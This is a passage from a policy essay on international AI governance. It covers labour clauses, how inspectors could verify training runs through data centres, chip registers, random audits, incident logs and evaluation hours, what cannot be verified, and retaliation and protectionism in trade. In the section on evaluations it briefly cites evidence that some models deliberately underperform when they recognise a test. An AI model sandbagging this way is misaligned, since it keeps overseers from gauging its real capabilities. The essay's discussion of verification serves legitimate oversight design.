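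Members could also use market access to enforce labour rules for data workers. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, Washington can ask Mexico to investigate a single factory accused of denying workers the right to organise, and can suspend that factory's tariff benefits. A similar clause could apply to a single labelling office. Labelled data has no tariff benefit to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the AI company that buys it.

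### What inspectors could check

All these designs depend on a way to tell whether developers comply. Large data centres are the easiest to find because they need grid connections, cooling and years of construction, and satellites can photograph them. But a training run at the common legal threshold no longer needs an unusually large site. The 25,000 chips that perform 10^26 operations in 116 days would draw about 35 megawatts with their servers and cooling, a small fraction of what the largest centres use. Inspectors could find the building and still not know whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

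A second way to check compliance is to track chips. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip an identity number, keeping a register of owners and auditing chips at random. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips of the same kind. To secretly train a model using 10^26 operations within a year, it would have to divert about 8,000 of them, or 8 percent. An inspector who examined 40 chips at random would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one diverted chip.

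Verifying what a chip has been used for is difficult. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Such methods still need development and testing, and they would miss smuggled or unregistered chips, just as the IAEA's list of sites omitted Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

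Inspectors can learn things from company records that they can't learn from hardware. They could compare a developer's declared training compute with its electricity bills and chip purchases, and read its incident log. An inspector with the right to read OpenAI's log could have told Australia about the Medicare intrusion roughly four weeks before the company did.

Inspectors can also check independent evaluations. Mehta suggests counting the hours experts spend attacking a model and multiplying them by a factor for access, from 1 for full access to the model's weights to 0.2 for prompting alone. If the testers are equally independent, 500 hours of prompting would then count the same as 100 hours with the weights. He offers these factors as placeholders, but the method would stop a company from presenting a long, shallow test as a thorough one. He also cites evidence that some models deliberately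 perform worse when they recognise a test, which more hours alone won't fix.

Most regulators couldn't do much of this today. Chatham House says the major laboratories spend more in a single week than the £100 million Britain gave its AI institute for its first two years. Regulators also lack the computing power to test the largest models themselves.

### What nobody can verify yet

Outsiders cannot easily tell how a laboratory uses its own models, because the same chips can serve customers, run experiments or let a model write its successor's code. According to CNA, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had resumed the training it suspended in September, after tightening security and barring internet access. The public had only the company's word that it had taken these measures. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could check such a claim, but today they are there at the company's invitation.

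Inspectors also can't measure progress in algorithms, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics, with no building, shipment or electricity use for them to detect. Belfield's plan assumes that capability will keep depending on large amounts of computing power. He concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or companies could spread training over many small sites.

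Copied weights are the hardest to trace. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors can judge how well a company guards its weights, but Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

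A common minimum could therefore include some duties that outsiders can check fairly well, such as notifying a government of large training runs, keeping incident logs and giving evaluators access. A worldwide ban on secretly using AI to improve AI would rest mostly on trust. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail unless commitments can be checked. That seems too strong for reporting duties between friendly governments, which already share information they can't fully verify, but it fits any limit on the pace of AI development agreed between Washington and Beijing.

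### Retaliation and protectionism

A country that shuts out a foreign model loses the use of it, and its hospitals and software companies may fall behind. The exporting country can also retaliate. In the game with p = 2, suppose B is lax and will retaliate if A imposes the penalty, lowering A's payoff by r. If B gives in, A's payoff before retaliation rises from −6 to 0. If A thinks there is only a one-in-three chance of that, its expected gain is 2, so it should accept an r of no more than 2.

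Washington has made r look large. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and the minimum-tax exemption followed a similar threat. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons the EU has moved away from safety towards competitiveness. The United States could also withhold models, as it showed with Fable 5. A club can lower r for each member by promising a joint response, so that Washington would have to punish all of them at once. Members that depend on American military protection might still back down.

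The charge of protectionism is partly fair, though a standard can protect the public even if some of its backers want it for other reasons. France has a leading developer, Mistral AI, which would gain customers if American models had to leave Europe. Oatley and Nabors (1998) make a similar argument about the Basel accord in *Redistributive Cooperation*, contending that American politicians wanted it partly to burden Japanese banks that were taking business from American ones.

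Trade law offers a way to tell when a country may restrict imports to enforce a standard. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles as American boats did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. The case concerned goods, and the rules on services, which probably cover online access to an AI model, have similar but narrower exceptions.

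An AI club could follow the same pattern by applying its rules to Mistral as strictly as to OpenAI, accepting foreign safeguards that work as well as its own, publishing its reasons for each refusal and letting the company or country appeal. The EU's aviation bans already work partly like this, since they refer to ICAO's standards, which non-European governments helped to write. An AI club that wrote its own standards would have to let outsiders help write them to match this.

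Fair procedure alone would not protect poorer countries. Few of them have a frontier developer to regulate, but under the broad version of jurisdictional certification, a Kenyan company that used AI to design its exports could lose customers because its government had no certified AI regulator. Limiting the ban to frontier models would protect that company. Labour clauses would still affect Kenya directly, and a country kept off a list of approved suppliers for years, as Kyrgyzstan's airlines were, might lose its data-labelling industry before it could comply.
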